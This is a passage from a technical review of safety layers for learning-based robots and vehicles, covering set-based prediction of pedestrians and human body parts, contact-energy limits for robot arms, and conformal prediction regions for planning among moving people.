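Koschi and Althoff add that a guarantee under stated assumptions is better than no guarantee, and that most probabilistic methods offer none. They also point out that SPOT drops an assumption as soon as someone violates it.

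The argument that this guarantee is better than none is convincing, at least for vehicles. Their bounds rest on physics and written rules, and the drives produced few violations of the acceleration and speed limits. For pedestrians, the term "lawful" is too strong, since someone running along a pavement at 3 m/s breaks no traffic rule but is outside the default bounds. Koschi concedes that the speed and acceleration limits for pedestrians are "difficult to argue for", since peak values are much higher than averages.

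Dropping an assumption helps only after someone has visibly violated it. One of the recordings used by Koschi and colleagues shows a pedestrian stepping onto the road away from any crossing. At first, the rules limit the predicted region, which gives the pedestrian enough room to stop but not to reach the other side. Half a second later, the pedestrian has gone further, and the region extends across the whole road. During that half second, the region leaves out where the pedestrian is about to go, and a car at 50 km/h would travel seven metres.

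This can end in a collision. Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h and a child is standing 14 metres ahead, 1.2 metres from the car's lane. Under the default limit of 1 m/s², the child needs 1.5 seconds to reach the lane. The car, which is 4.5 metres long, will have passed the child after 1.3 seconds, so the plan to drive on passes the check. The child then accelerates towards the road at 3 m/s² and reaches the lane after 0.9 seconds. Even if the layer detects this after 0.2 seconds, when the child has moved only 6 centimetres, and the car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the child at 13 km/h.

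The method by Koschi and colleagues can anticipate some violations. It includes the road in a pedestrian's region if the person is walking towards it too fast to stop at the edge. With their assumed deceleration of 0.6 m/s², someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs 1.6 metres to stop. They also suggest that a separate program for recognising intentions could drop the rules early, for instance for a child playing beside the road. If that program fails to recognise the danger, the rules stay in place and the prediction may still miss the violation.

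With a wider bound of 3 m/s² from the start, the plan to drive past in the example would have failed the check, and the car would have braked at once and stopped about two metres before the child. With this bound, the car would also brake like this for every child standing there, even if the child never moved.

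## A learning robot arm beside a person

A robot arm bolted to a table can stop within a fraction of a second and cannot strike anyone once it has stopped, so a safe terminal state is much easier to find than on a road. Prediction is harder, though, because the person works within the robot's reach. A single disc around the person, like the one for a pedestrian, would cover most of the table, so the safety layer has to predict the movement of each body part separately.

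*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents a safety layer for a six-joint arm controlled by a learned policy. The layer lets a movement continue only if the arm can stop completely before any part of the person could reach it.

### The person as a set of capsules

The layer encloses each part of the body in a capsule (a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end), or in a ball for the head and hands. These shapes make the check fast because two capsules overlap only if their centre lines are closer than the sum of their radii.

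Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, in *SaRA*, present an open-source tool that computes where these capsules could be after a time t. It starts from the measured positions of the joints and computes three regions:

- The speed region allows each joint to be up to v·t from its measured position, where v is 2 m/s for every part of the body.
- The acceleration region is a three-dimensional version of SPOT's acceleration disc, with limits of 50 m/s² for arms and hands, 25 m/s² for the head and 20 m/s² for the torso.
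- The reach region contains everything within a stretched arm's length of the shoulder or a stretched leg's length of the hip, both of which may also move.

SaRA enlarges the regions to allow for measurement errors and the thickness of the body. Each region contains the whole person, so a movement passes if the robot stays clear of at least one of them. SPOT intersects its regions, so it can also accept a movement that touches every region but not the part they all share. SaRA's rule is simpler, and computing all three regions and comparing them with the robot takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

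For a hand, the radius of the acceleration region exceeds that of the speed region after 0.08 seconds. A robot arm usually takes longer to stop, so the speed limit matters most. This limit, 2 m/s, comes from ISO 13855, an international standard for placing light curtains and other safeguards far enough from a machine. The standard gives engineers an accepted number, but people can move their hands faster.

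Schepp and colleagues tested the regions with a person wearing tracking markers, who approached a real arm, punched at its gripper, tried to headbutt it and moved a box. The arm always stopped in time, and every marker stayed inside all three regions. This is a lenient conformance test because the ball around each wrist has an extra radius of 20.5 centimetres to cover the hand. A wrist could therefore average 3 m/s during a 0.2-second stop without its marker leaving the ball.

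### How much clearance a hand needs

Suppose a hand can move at 2 m/s and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to react and stop. The hand can cover 0.6 metres in that time, so the arm needs at least that much clearance.

With Schepp and colleagues' values, a measurement delay of 10 milliseconds adds 2 centimetres to the required distance, and the position error adds 4 millimetres. The sensors locate the wrist, so the hand adds another 20.5 centimetres. The total distance between the measured wrist and the arm is then 83 centimetres. If the arm also moves 15 centimetres towards the hand while braking, the starting distance has to be 98 centimetres.

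The required clearance shrinks as the arm slows down, because a slower arm stops sooner. An arm that has started to brake may therefore pass the check again and continue at a lower speed. In the tests by Schepp and colleagues, braking took 0.187 seconds on average and 0.528 seconds at most. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.37 metres in the average time and 1.06 metres in the longest.

### Stopping along the planned path

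The policy chooses a new target position for the joints every 200 milliseconds, but the layer runs every 4 milliseconds. Each time, it checks the next short piece of the planned movement followed by the fail-safe manoeuvre, which is braking to a complete stop. It encloses the motion of each robot link in capsules and checks whether they overlap the person's regions at any time until the arm would be at rest. If they do, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre verified in the previous step.

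The arm starts at rest, and every verified piece can end in a stop, so the induction from the first section applies. The arm brakes along the path it was already on, so braking changes only the timing of the movement and never swings the arm into a new area. The joints normally accelerate at up to 2 rad/s² but may brake at 10 rad/s², so a joint at its top speed of 2 rad/s stops in about 0.23 seconds.

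The robot's own region is small because its plan is known. The capsules treat the motion between two points in time as a straight line. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) bounds the resulting error by a·Δt²/8, where a is the largest acceleration and Δt is the time between the points. At 10 m/s² and 4 milliseconds, the bound is 0.02 millimetres. The 2022 experiments assume that the motors follow the plan exactly, so a real arm needs an extra margin for control errors.

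Checking each action in short pieces also lets the arm work closer to the person. If the layer had to approve a whole 200-millisecond action at once, the hand could move another 40 centimetres before braking began. But checking in pieces means the layer may interrupt an action partway through.

### Results beside a recorded worker

Thumm and Althoff tested the method in simulation. The person was a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to the table and working with a wrench. In each run, they shifted the recording by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and up to one second in time. The policy received the positions of the person's head and wrists relative to the gripper.

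In one experiment, the arm had to reach random target positions. In the other, the person stood in the direct path to the target, so the arm had to go around or wait. The baseline was the same learning algorithm without the layer.

| Experiment | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets | Dangerous collisions in about 20% of runs, target reached in about 65% | No dangerous collisions, target reached in about 65% |
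| Person in the way | Dangerous collisions in almost every run at first and about 25% later, never learned to reach the target | No dangerous collisions, learned to move around the person |

Unlike on the motorway, the layer did not reduce the share of targets reached. It helped when the person was in the way. This is probably because a collision ended the run, while an arm that stopped could continue and learn a way around the person. Thumm and Althoff also gave the baseline a large penalty for collisions and let it act up to 250 times per second, but neither change improved its training.

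With random targets, about 25% of the protected agent's runs timed out, mostly with the person blocking the way. In the remaining 10%, the person walked into the stationary arm.

Each agent trained for 6,000 runs without a dangerous collision. However, every run replayed the same recording of a worker who neither reacts to the arm nor makes sudden movements. The result shows that the layer works as designed, but it hardly tests whether 2 m/s is a high enough limit.

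### What a stopped arm can still do

Stopping suits an arm better than a car because no traffic approaches from behind. The arm can hold its position for as long as necessary, and it stays still while someone is touching it because the regions overlap. The guarantee is a form of passive safety, so Thumm and Althoff call it a "safe collision" when a person touches the stopped arm.

The person can still get hurt. Someone who turns around quickly may hit their head on the robot arm, and a sharp tool in the gripper can cut a hand that brushes against it. A person may also get their own arm stuck by pushing it into a narrow gap between the robot and the table. The check also doesn't cover objects that fall from the gripper.

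The guarantee also requires the layer to have everyone's position. In the tests by Schepp and colleagues, the person wore markers, but a visitor to a factory would not be wearing them. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the markers with cameras and the worst-case regions with statistical ones from a neural network. The median volume of these regions is 7.6 times smaller than with the 2 m/s assumption.

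With the smaller regions, the rate of dangerous failures is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, with 99.999% confidence. The worst-case regions, using the same cameras, achieved 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Both are below the limit of 10⁻⁶ that collaborative robots commonly have to meet, but the smaller regions come close to it. These figures apply to a simulated workplace where a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. Thumm and colleagues also removed all test motions faster than 2 m/s, so the failure rates exclude the movements that are hardest to predict.

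### Fewer sudden stops

An arm that keeps braking abruptly wears out its joints and annoys the person beside it. In the 2023 work on reducing interventions, the safety layer intervened in 2.5% of the policy's steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. At 2.5%, a full run of 400 steps would have ten interventions.

The remedy is to check each action as a whole before it starts, including the braking that would follow. If the action could trigger an intervention, one of two methods changes it:

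- Proactive replacement draws random actions until one passes the check. If none does, the arm executes a neutral action, such as staying where it is.
- Proactive projection shortens the movement, so that the gripper goes as far towards its intended position as it can without entering the person's region. If the gripper is already inside that region, it moves to the nearest point outside.

Safety does not depend on these methods, because the layer still checks every short piece. Both methods reduced interventions to about 0.25% of steps. Projection lowered the reward slightly, while replacement did not. But on a benchmark with a small wheeled robot among obstacles, replacement often failed to find a permissible action, and projection worked much better.

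The simpler alternative is to penalise the policy for each intervention. This raised the reward in the pendulum and drone experiments described earlier, but it was hard to tune for the wheeled robot. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the robot avoid interventions even when that meant neglecting its task. Another approach, which trains the policy to keep interventions below a set number, failed to produce a useful policy for the arm.

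### Allowing gentle contact

Requiring a full stop is strict when a person and a robot share a small table. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) measured how much this rule limits the robot's movement. They recorded six people at five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated an arm beside them. With the full-stop rule, the arm completed 59.2% of the movement it would have made without any protection. With a fixed zone that stops the arm whenever someone enters, it completed only 6.8%.

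The SARA shield method permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below a limit, which depends on the part of the body, the shape of the tool and whether the person could get clamped. In industrial safety rules, this is called power and force limiting. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of the robot standard ISO 10218 now includes the formerly separate specification for collaborative robots. An earlier version of the shield in *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for learning agents, slowed the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any possible contact.

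| Body part | Blunt contact | Edge, person free to move | Edge, person clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.375 J | 0.02 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.2 J | 0.02 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.11 J | 0.02 J |

With an effective robot mass of 4.3 kilograms, as in one of the experiments, 0.375 joules correspond to 0.42 m/s and 0.02 joules to 0.10 m/s, so the permitted speed depends heavily on whether clamping is possible. The layer rules out clamping if the person's region doesn't reach the table, if the gap between robot and table is wider than the body part, or if the robot is moving away from the table. It makes similar checks for clamping between two robot links.

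With these limits, the arm completed 92.6% of its movement, or 82.3% when the layer treated every contact as possible clamping. A real arm completed 93.7% with SARA shield and 55.9% with the full-stop rule. Thumm and colleagues also let the arm press against a force sensor, taking five measurements for each of four tool shapes and five body parts. No measurement exceeded its limit.

However, the guarantee needs a stronger assumption about the person than the full-stop rule does. The layer predicts that people may move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction, but its energy calculation assumes that they don't actively move into a painful contact. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms moving at 1.6 m/s carries 0.77 joules, which exceeds the limit of 0.49 joules, so a person can be hurt by hitting an arm that is standing still. The limits are also uncertain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*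 (2026), a review of such constraints, reports ambiguities in how to interpret them and differences between people.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applies the same thresholds to a robot in production. The robot's highest kinetic energy was 0.295 joules, below the limits for blunt contact with the hands, arms and torso. The analysis leaves out the face, for which the limit in the table is 0.11 joules.

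Some tasks involve contact with a person. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to pick small objects from a person's open palm. When rewarded only for reaching the object, the arm exceeded the force limit of 50 newtons in 52% of simulated attempts. Adding rewards for low force, smooth motion and a slow final approach reduced this to 0.2%, with a success rate of about 87%. For the real arm, they added a layer that caps the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 joules, which limits its speed to 0.80 m/s for an assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the force stayed below 10 newtons.

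This layer needs no prediction because the cap applies wherever the person is. However, it enforces a speed limit, and relies on an energy budget that Mulkana and colleagues chose by experiment to keep the contact force within 50 newtons. A stiffer contact produces a higher force from the same energy, so the 50-newton limit is less certain than the cap itself.

### A learned backup that dodges

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) replaces braking with a backup policy trained only to avoid collisions. Before the arm executes an action, a physics simulator runs that action and then up to three seconds of the backup policy's evasive movements. If the simulated arm hits nothing, the real arm executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

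The arm avoids collisions as long as the simulation matches reality and the arm finds a new collision-free backup before the previous one runs out. The simulation matches reality if the obstacles move in a known way, like the asteroid and the space station that orbit the arm in one test environment. In another, a ball flies along a predictable curve, but the direction of the next ball is random. In the third, a person ignores the robot and moves a hand to a random point that the policy does not know.

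The table shows the average time to a collision when the arm's task policy acts at random. The learned backup has a horizon of two seconds.

| Protection | Orbiting objects | Thrown balls | Person's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
| Braking to a standstill | 13.9 s | 21.3 s | 31.9 s |
| Learned backup | Over 2,000 s | 160 s | 72 s |
| Learned backup, future motion known | Over 2,000 s | 165 s | Over 2,000 s |

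For the person, the time falls from over 2,000 seconds to 72 when the simulation has to estimate where the hand is going. One simulated motion gives little information about the others the person might make, whereas a set-based prediction covers every motion within its assumed limits.

The figures for braking look poor partly because they include contacts where the hand or ball hits an arm that has already stopped, which Thumm and Althoff would classify as safe. The braking method in this comparison also does not take moving obstacles into account when triggering a stop. The table therefore shows that dodging avoids more contacts than standing still, but not that it protects people better than a layer that stops the arm in time.

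The simulation is also slow. With a horizon of two seconds, it took more than twice as long as the motion it simulated, and about five times as long when it included the person. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to estimate the risk of a collision directly, which takes less than a fifth of the available time. The backup policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold makes collisions rarer but interrupts the task more often, and the networks' errors add to the risk.

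With this version, arms trained to reach targets beside the simulated person collided every 96 to 191 seconds on average, depending on the settings. In a basketball task with the same person, collisions were over 20,000 seconds apart on average, so the risk depends heavily on the task. When Kiemel and colleagues ran a trained policy on a real arm, they used only the orbiting objects and assumed that these moved as they had in training.

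A learned backup is most useful where stopping does not help, as with the thrown balls or some aircraft in flight. An arm beside a person can combine dodging with a guaranteed stop. Thumm and Althoff's policy learned by itself to move around the worker, while safety still depended on the braking check.

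## Prediction regions that hold with a chosen probability

Most of the safety layers described so far rely on a limit that engineers set in advance, such as 2 m/s for a hand, and use recordings only to check it. With conformal prediction, engineers instead choose how often the prediction may fail, and recordings of real motion determine how large the prediction region must be.

### From past errors to a radius

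Suppose a neural network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and nobody knows how its errors are distributed. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, turns its output into a region as follows:

1. Train the network on one part of the recordings and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Apply it to K other recordings, the calibration data, and measure the distance between the predicted and the real position in each. This distance is the score.
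3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and add infinity at the end of the list.
4. Choose an allowed failure rate δ and take the score with the rank p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Draw a circle with this radius around every new prediction.

With 99 calibration recordings and a failure rate of 5%, the rank is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.6 metres, each new region is a circle with a radius of 0.6 metres.

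The proof assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, which means that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent samples from the same distribution have this property. When the new pedestrian's still unknown error is added to the 99 calibration errors, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. In general, the probability is p/(K+1), which is at least 1 − δ. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that it is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(K+1), so the region covers hardly more cases than the engineer asked for.

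This argument holds for any network, so a bad predictor gets the same guarantee as a good one. Its region is larger, though, and may even be infinite, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The region is also infinite if there are too few recordings. With ten recordings and a failure rate of 5%, the rank is 11, and the 11th entry in the list is the infinity at the end. A finite radius at this failure rate requires at least 19 recordings.

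### Covering a whole horizon

A planner needs prediction regions for many future time steps, and they should all hold at once. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) calibrate the region for each time step separately, dividing the allowed failure rate equally among them. The probability that at least one region fails is at most the sum of the individual failure rates, so it stays within the allowed rate.

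Dividing the allowed failure probability among the time steps increases the amount of calibration data needed. With 20 steps and a total failure probability of 5%, each step may fail in only 0.25% of cases. The rank ⌈(K+1) × 0.9975⌉ must not exceed the number of calibration trajectories K, so K must be at least 399. With exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest calibration error at that step, so a single unusual trajectory can determine it.

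| Total failure rate | Steps | Failure rate per step | Fewest calibration trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.25% | 399 |
| 5% | 60 | 0.083% | 1,199 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.0125% | 7,999 |

Splitting the failure rate also makes the regions larger than necessary. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is usually outside several regions in a row, but the sum counts each miss separately. Lindemann and colleagues' first test shows the effect. They simulated three pedestrians with ORCA, a fixed rule by which every agent computes a velocity that avoids the others, and calibrated the regions for 20 steps (2.5 seconds) on 2,000 trajectories. The promised coverage, the share of cases in which the real motion stays inside the regions, was 95%. The measured coverage was 99.6%, or 498 of 500 test trajectories.

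The alternative is to score each trajectory by its largest prediction error over the whole horizon. One quantile of these scores then bounds the error at every step, and 19 trajectories are enough for a 5% failure probability. Predictions get worse with time, so engineers first divide each error by a typical error for that step. Otherwise, the large errors at the last steps would determine the radius for every step.

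### Planning around the regions

Lindemann and colleagues use the regions in model predictive control. Before each action, the planner searches for the sequence of actions that best meets its objective while keeping the ego agent at least ε + C from every predicted position. Here C is the region's radius for that step, and ε is the minimum distance required from the actual person. If the person is within C of the predicted position, the ego agent is at least ε from the person. The ego agent executes the first action, observes everyone again and plans again.

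The ego agent is guaranteed to keep the distance ε throughout the run with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that the optimisation has a solution at every step. The proof uses only the regions for one step ahead, because the planner checks each action against a new prediction just before the agent executes it. The regions further ahead help the planner avoid dead ends but do not rule them out. This planner has no stored fail-safe manoeuvre, so the guarantee ends as soon as the optimisation fails.

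The larger experiment took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car had to cross an intersection with four pedestrians who walked to random destinations at random speeds. Lindemann and colleagues recorded 2,600 trajectories and used 1,000 for training an LSTM network, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car planned five seconds ahead and updated its plan twice a second. It came closer to a pedestrian than allowed in one of the 100 test runs. The regions for one step ahead contained the pedestrians in 99.985% of cases, compared with the 99.83% that the theory required.

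The result is good, but the experiment does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Each run lasted 60 steps, and Lindemann and colleagues divided the 5% by only 30 because they had few calibration trajectories, although by the rank formula their 1,500 would have been just enough for 60 steps. Over 60 steps, the same sum allows a failure rate of 10%. They also used the smallest radius found at any time for each look-ahead, and let the planner violate the distance constraint, with a penalty, when it would otherwise have found no solution. These changes make the planner more practical, but the proof does not cover them. One violation in 100 runs is still decent evidence, as it puts the true rate below about 4.7% with 95% confidence.

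### A learned filter for a learned controller

*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) applies such regions to a controller already trained with reinforcement learning. The controller, GA3C-CADRL, steers a robot to a goal through a group of moving agents, but the robot sometimes hits one of them. Strawn and colleagues leave the controller unchanged and train a second neural network, the filter, to correct its actions.

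At every step, an LSTM network predicts the other agents' next seven positions, which cover 0.7 seconds. A simulation then works out where the controller would take the robot in that time. The filter receives both results and the conformal radii, and returns seven corrected actions, of which the robot executes the first. The training objective is to minimise

Σₕ ‖x̄ₕ − x̂ₕ‖²

subject to ‖ŷₕʲ − x̂ₕ‖ ≥ Cₕ + ε for every step h and every other agent j.

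Here x̄ₕ is the robot's position under the original controller, x̂ₕ is its position under the filter, and ŷₕʲ is the predicted position of agent j. Cₕ is the conformal radius, and ε is 0.5 metres. The filter should therefore keep the robot outside the enlarged regions and as close as possible to its positions under the original controller.

Strawn and colleagues compared the filtered controller with the original one. They trained a second filter for a robot that follows ORCA, which is more cautious. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents. The share of goals reached is calculated from the collisions and time-outs.

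| Controller | Collisions | Time-outs | Goal reached | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C-CADRL | 49 | 14 | 93.7% | 7.5 s |
| GA3C-CADRL with filter | 10 | 8 | 98.2% | 8.3 s |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 97.0% | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 98.3% | 8.4 s |

The filter removed about 80% of the learned controller's collisions, and the robot took 10% longer to reach the goal. For ORCA, the filter mainly reduced time-outs. A third filter used regions based on a Gaussian model of the errors. These contained the other agents in 100% of cases instead of 99%, but they were so large that the robot needed 10.1 seconds on average to reach the goal.

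The learned filter may return an action that enters a prediction region, and nothing checks the action before the robot executes it. Standard training cannot enforce strict constraints on a neural network, so Strawn and colleagues added the constraints to the cost as penalties and minimised the total. They state the guarantee only "under the assumption that the safety filter achieves the objective", and acknowledge that it may not hold exactly, partly because the training is approximate. Checking the filter's output would catch actions that enter a region, but the robot would then also need a verified manoeuvre for when the check fails.

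Strawn and colleagues allow a failure rate of 1% over 80 steps, which requires 7,999 calibration trajectories, but they used 1,000. With that number, the formula in their paper gives an infinite radius. The finite radii they report must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that divides the 1% by the seven predicted steps, for which 699 trajectories are enough. The ten collisions in 1,000 runs happen to equal the allowed 1%, but this was observed in one simulator and does not follow from the theorem.

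### What a coverage of 95% promises

The guarantee holds on average over situations like those in the calibration data, not for each situation separately. Suppose 90% of the recorded pedestrians are adults walking steadily, whose regions hold in 99% of cases, and 10% are children playing, whose regions hold in only 59%. The average is 95%, which meets a 95% guarantee even though the regions fail in 41% of cases with children. The guarantee also does not cover an agent that meets children more often than they appear in the recordings, for example because its policy has learned to take a short cut past a school.

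Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee 95% coverage in every possible situation unless its regions are uselessly large. Engineers can calibrate separately for a few groups, such as adults and children, if the sensors can tell them apart. Each group then needs its own recordings, at least 399 in the 20-step example.

The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. With 99 recordings, the true coverage of the regions lies between 91% and 98% in nine cases out of ten, and an engineer who happened to record calm pedestrians gets coverage near the lower end. More recordings narrow this range. Engineers can also aim for higher coverage than they need. With 1,000 recordings, a standard correction is to choose the radius for about 94% coverage in order to be 95% sure of at least 90%.

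A failure rate of 5% per run is high for a machine that works around people, even though most misses do not lead to a collision. If a delivery robot makes 100 trips a day, someone can leave a predicted region on five of them without violating the guarantee. Lower rates require far more data. For a rate of one failure in a million trips, the rank formula requires at least 999,999 calibration trajectories, even with a single score for the whole horizon.

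### People react to the robot

The proof requires the new situation to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. This can fail when the robot uses a new policy, because people respond to what the robot does. Lindemann and colleagues therefore assume that the robot's actions do not affect how others move, which they consider approximately true for a car that drives conservatively.

For a learning agent, the assumption is much harder to defend. Suppose an engineer calibrates the regions while a car drives slowly and pedestrians walk on undisturbed. Small prediction errors give small regions, so the car learns to pass closer and faster. Pedestrians now stop or jump back, and the old regions no longer fit their movements. If the engineer recalibrates, the regions grow, the car drives more cautiously, and the pedestrians change their behaviour again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues call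 this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025). Set-based prediction avoids it as long as people stay within the assumed limits, because its regions do not depend on how often people make each movement.

Strawn and colleagues checked for signs of the problem in simulation. They sorted test trajectories into four groups by how close the agents came to one another and compared the prediction errors. The errors looked nearly identical in the three closest groups and differed slightly in the fourth, which had few trajectories. This suggests that close encounters did not make the predictions much worse, but the comparison does not test what happens when the robot's policy changes.

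Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a car drives past a pedestrian who steps away from it. The predictor was designed to ignore this reaction. With a fixed radius of about 0.54, coverage fell from the intended 90% to almost zero. Keeping it at 90% would have required a radius of about 0.78. The drop is so steep because the simulated pedestrians all react in the same way, apart from a little random noise, so a radius that is too small for one is too small for nearly all. Real people vary more, so coverage would probably fall less abruptly.

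Their remedy is to change the policy in small steps and to pay for each step with a safety margin:

1. Start with a radius that is large enough to be safe for the first policy.
2. Run this policy many times and compute the conformal radius q from the new data.
3. Before changing the policy, enlarge q by the most that the change could affect other people's motion.
4. Compute the new policy with the enlarged radius, and repeat from step 2.

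The margin depends on the new policy, which depends on the radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this with a constant κ, which bounds how much the required radius can change when the planned radius changes by one unit. If the current radius r is larger than q, the next one is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a second simulation, a quadcopter with a learned navigation policy flew among five others. The initial radius was 8 metres, and the measured q was 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the next radius was 3.82 metres, and after five updates it was about 1 metre.

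In the car simulation, this method kept coverage at the intended level while the radius shrank. Recalibrating without the margin led to coverage near zero in the early rounds. In the quadcopter simulation, however, no method caused a collision, including those that ignored the problem. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that all the quadcopters had learned to avoid one another during joint training, so a change in one policy hardly affected the others. The objection is therefore more serious when the people or machines nearby react strongly.

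The method needs a known bound on that reaction, which is a strong assumption about people. A pedestrian may wait while a car approaches at 20 km/h but step out when it slows to 18, so a small change in the policy can produce a very different path. The method also needs new data after every policy change, which took 1,000 runs per round in the car simulation. A reinforcement learning agent may update its policy thousands of times during training, so it would be more practical to calibrate only a few versions that are ready for use.

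Simulating people is an easier way to get such data. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) let a robot draft a plan, simulate how the crowd would respond, calibrate the regions on this simulation and then revise the plan. With ten people, the regions contained the real paths 93% of the time, compared with 85% for regions calibrated on people without a robot present. Both exceed the 75% target, and the robot reached its goal about equally often (98 and 99 of 100 runs).

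The comparison favours the method because the same rule, ORCA, controlled the people in both the calibration and the test. The guarantee also requires the revisions to settle on a stable plan. Even then, the 75% applies only to one person at a time. The formula adds up a 5% failure rate for each person at each time step, which comes to 25% for one person over five steps and 250% for all ten people, so it gives no guarantee for the crowd as a whole.

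*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) carries the idea of a margin for each policy change over to teams of robots. It also reviews other remedies, including one that guarantees a stable end result but not coverage in the steps before it. The next section describes methods that update the bounds during operation, which guarantee coverage only on average over a long time.

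### Calibrating the agent's own motion

Conformal prediction can also cover errors in the model of the ego agent. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, consider robots with unknown equations of motion. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and conformal prediction puts a region around each predicted state. The policy passes the check for a given starting state if none of these regions contains a forbidden state. The obstacles in these tasks do not move, so the method does not address how to predict the motion of other people.

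Ma and colleagues train the policy and the regions together. Besides the usual reward, the policy is rewarded for keeping its regions away from forbidden states, and the training extends the horizon step by step. They then calibrate on 1,000 trajectories and check 2,000 new starting states. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they verified the policy for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of five other safe learning methods gave a useful guarantee beyond about 20 steps. On the drone tasks, two of the other methods did equally well in the verification, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still. Some of the other methods achieved higher reward on other tasks, but with much weaker safety results.

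Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, Ma and colleagues can guarantee safety with a probability of only about 83%. They take the share of starting states that pass, subtract a statistical margin of 3 percentage points, and multiply the result by 0.9 for the coverage and by 0.95 for the confidence. The theorem assumes that the coverage holds for every starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction provides it only on average. This matters little here, because with average coverage one can subtract 10 percentage points instead of multiplying by 0.9, and the best possible result is still about 83%.

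Changed behaviour is easier to handle in these tasks because nobody else reacts. A new policy visits different states, where the learned model may be less accurate, but the engineer can calibrate again after training.

### Objects that are about to fall

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) calibrates predictions of physical events. In one scenario, a four-legged robot walks towards a lamp that is coming loose from the ceiling. The floor below is clear, so a safety layer that checks only for current obstacles lets the robot continue.

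A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, estimates from a short video when the lamp could come off. A simple model of falling objects then computes a trajectory for each possible moment, up to 17 in total. Conformal prediction adds a margin for the remaining error in position. Kim and colleagues use a single score, the largest scaled error over all objects, observation times and future times, and calibrate it on 1,000 trajectories for a failure rate of 5%.

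Their safety layer also keeps braking available as a backup, which Lindemann and colleagues' planner does not. It changes the robot's command only as much as needed to ensure that the robot could still brake without entering a predicted region and remain safe afterwards. In one run, the robot began to brake 2.9 seconds before the lamp came off completely, waited, and then walked around the debris.

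Kim and colleagues compared the methods in 150 simulated episodes each, with falling lamps, stacks of blocks hit by a ball, and falling dominoes.

| Method | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Safety filter without a backup, current obstacles only | 20.0% |
| Learned navigation model (OmniVLA) | 37.3% |
| Safety filter with braking as a backup, current obstacles only | 43.3% |
| Predicted events, without the conformal margin | 98.7% |
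| Predicted events, with the conformal margin | 99.3% |

Predicting the event accounts for almost all of the improvement, even without the conformal margin. Adding the margin resulted in one fewer collision (149 safe episodes instead of 148), which could easily be chance. The margin provides the guarantee, but this experiment is too small to show a practical benefit. An episode also counts as safe if the robot stops and never reaches its goal.

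The guarantee covers only objects listed in advance, and Kim and colleagues assume that the robot does not influence how these objects move. This assumption is reasonable for a lamp, which falls at the same moment whether or not a robot is approaching. They leave to future work the cases where it would not be reasonable, such as a stack of boxes that the robot might bump into.

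## Flying among moving obstacles with bounds adjusted during operation

Recalibrating the prediction regions before each policy change requires new recordings. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) instead corrects the regions while the system is running. Its method, adaptive conformal inference, enlarges the next region if the obstacle falls outside the current one and shrinks it slightly otherwise.

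The method has a target failure rate δ, and computes the region at step t for a working rate δₜ. After each step, it sets

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

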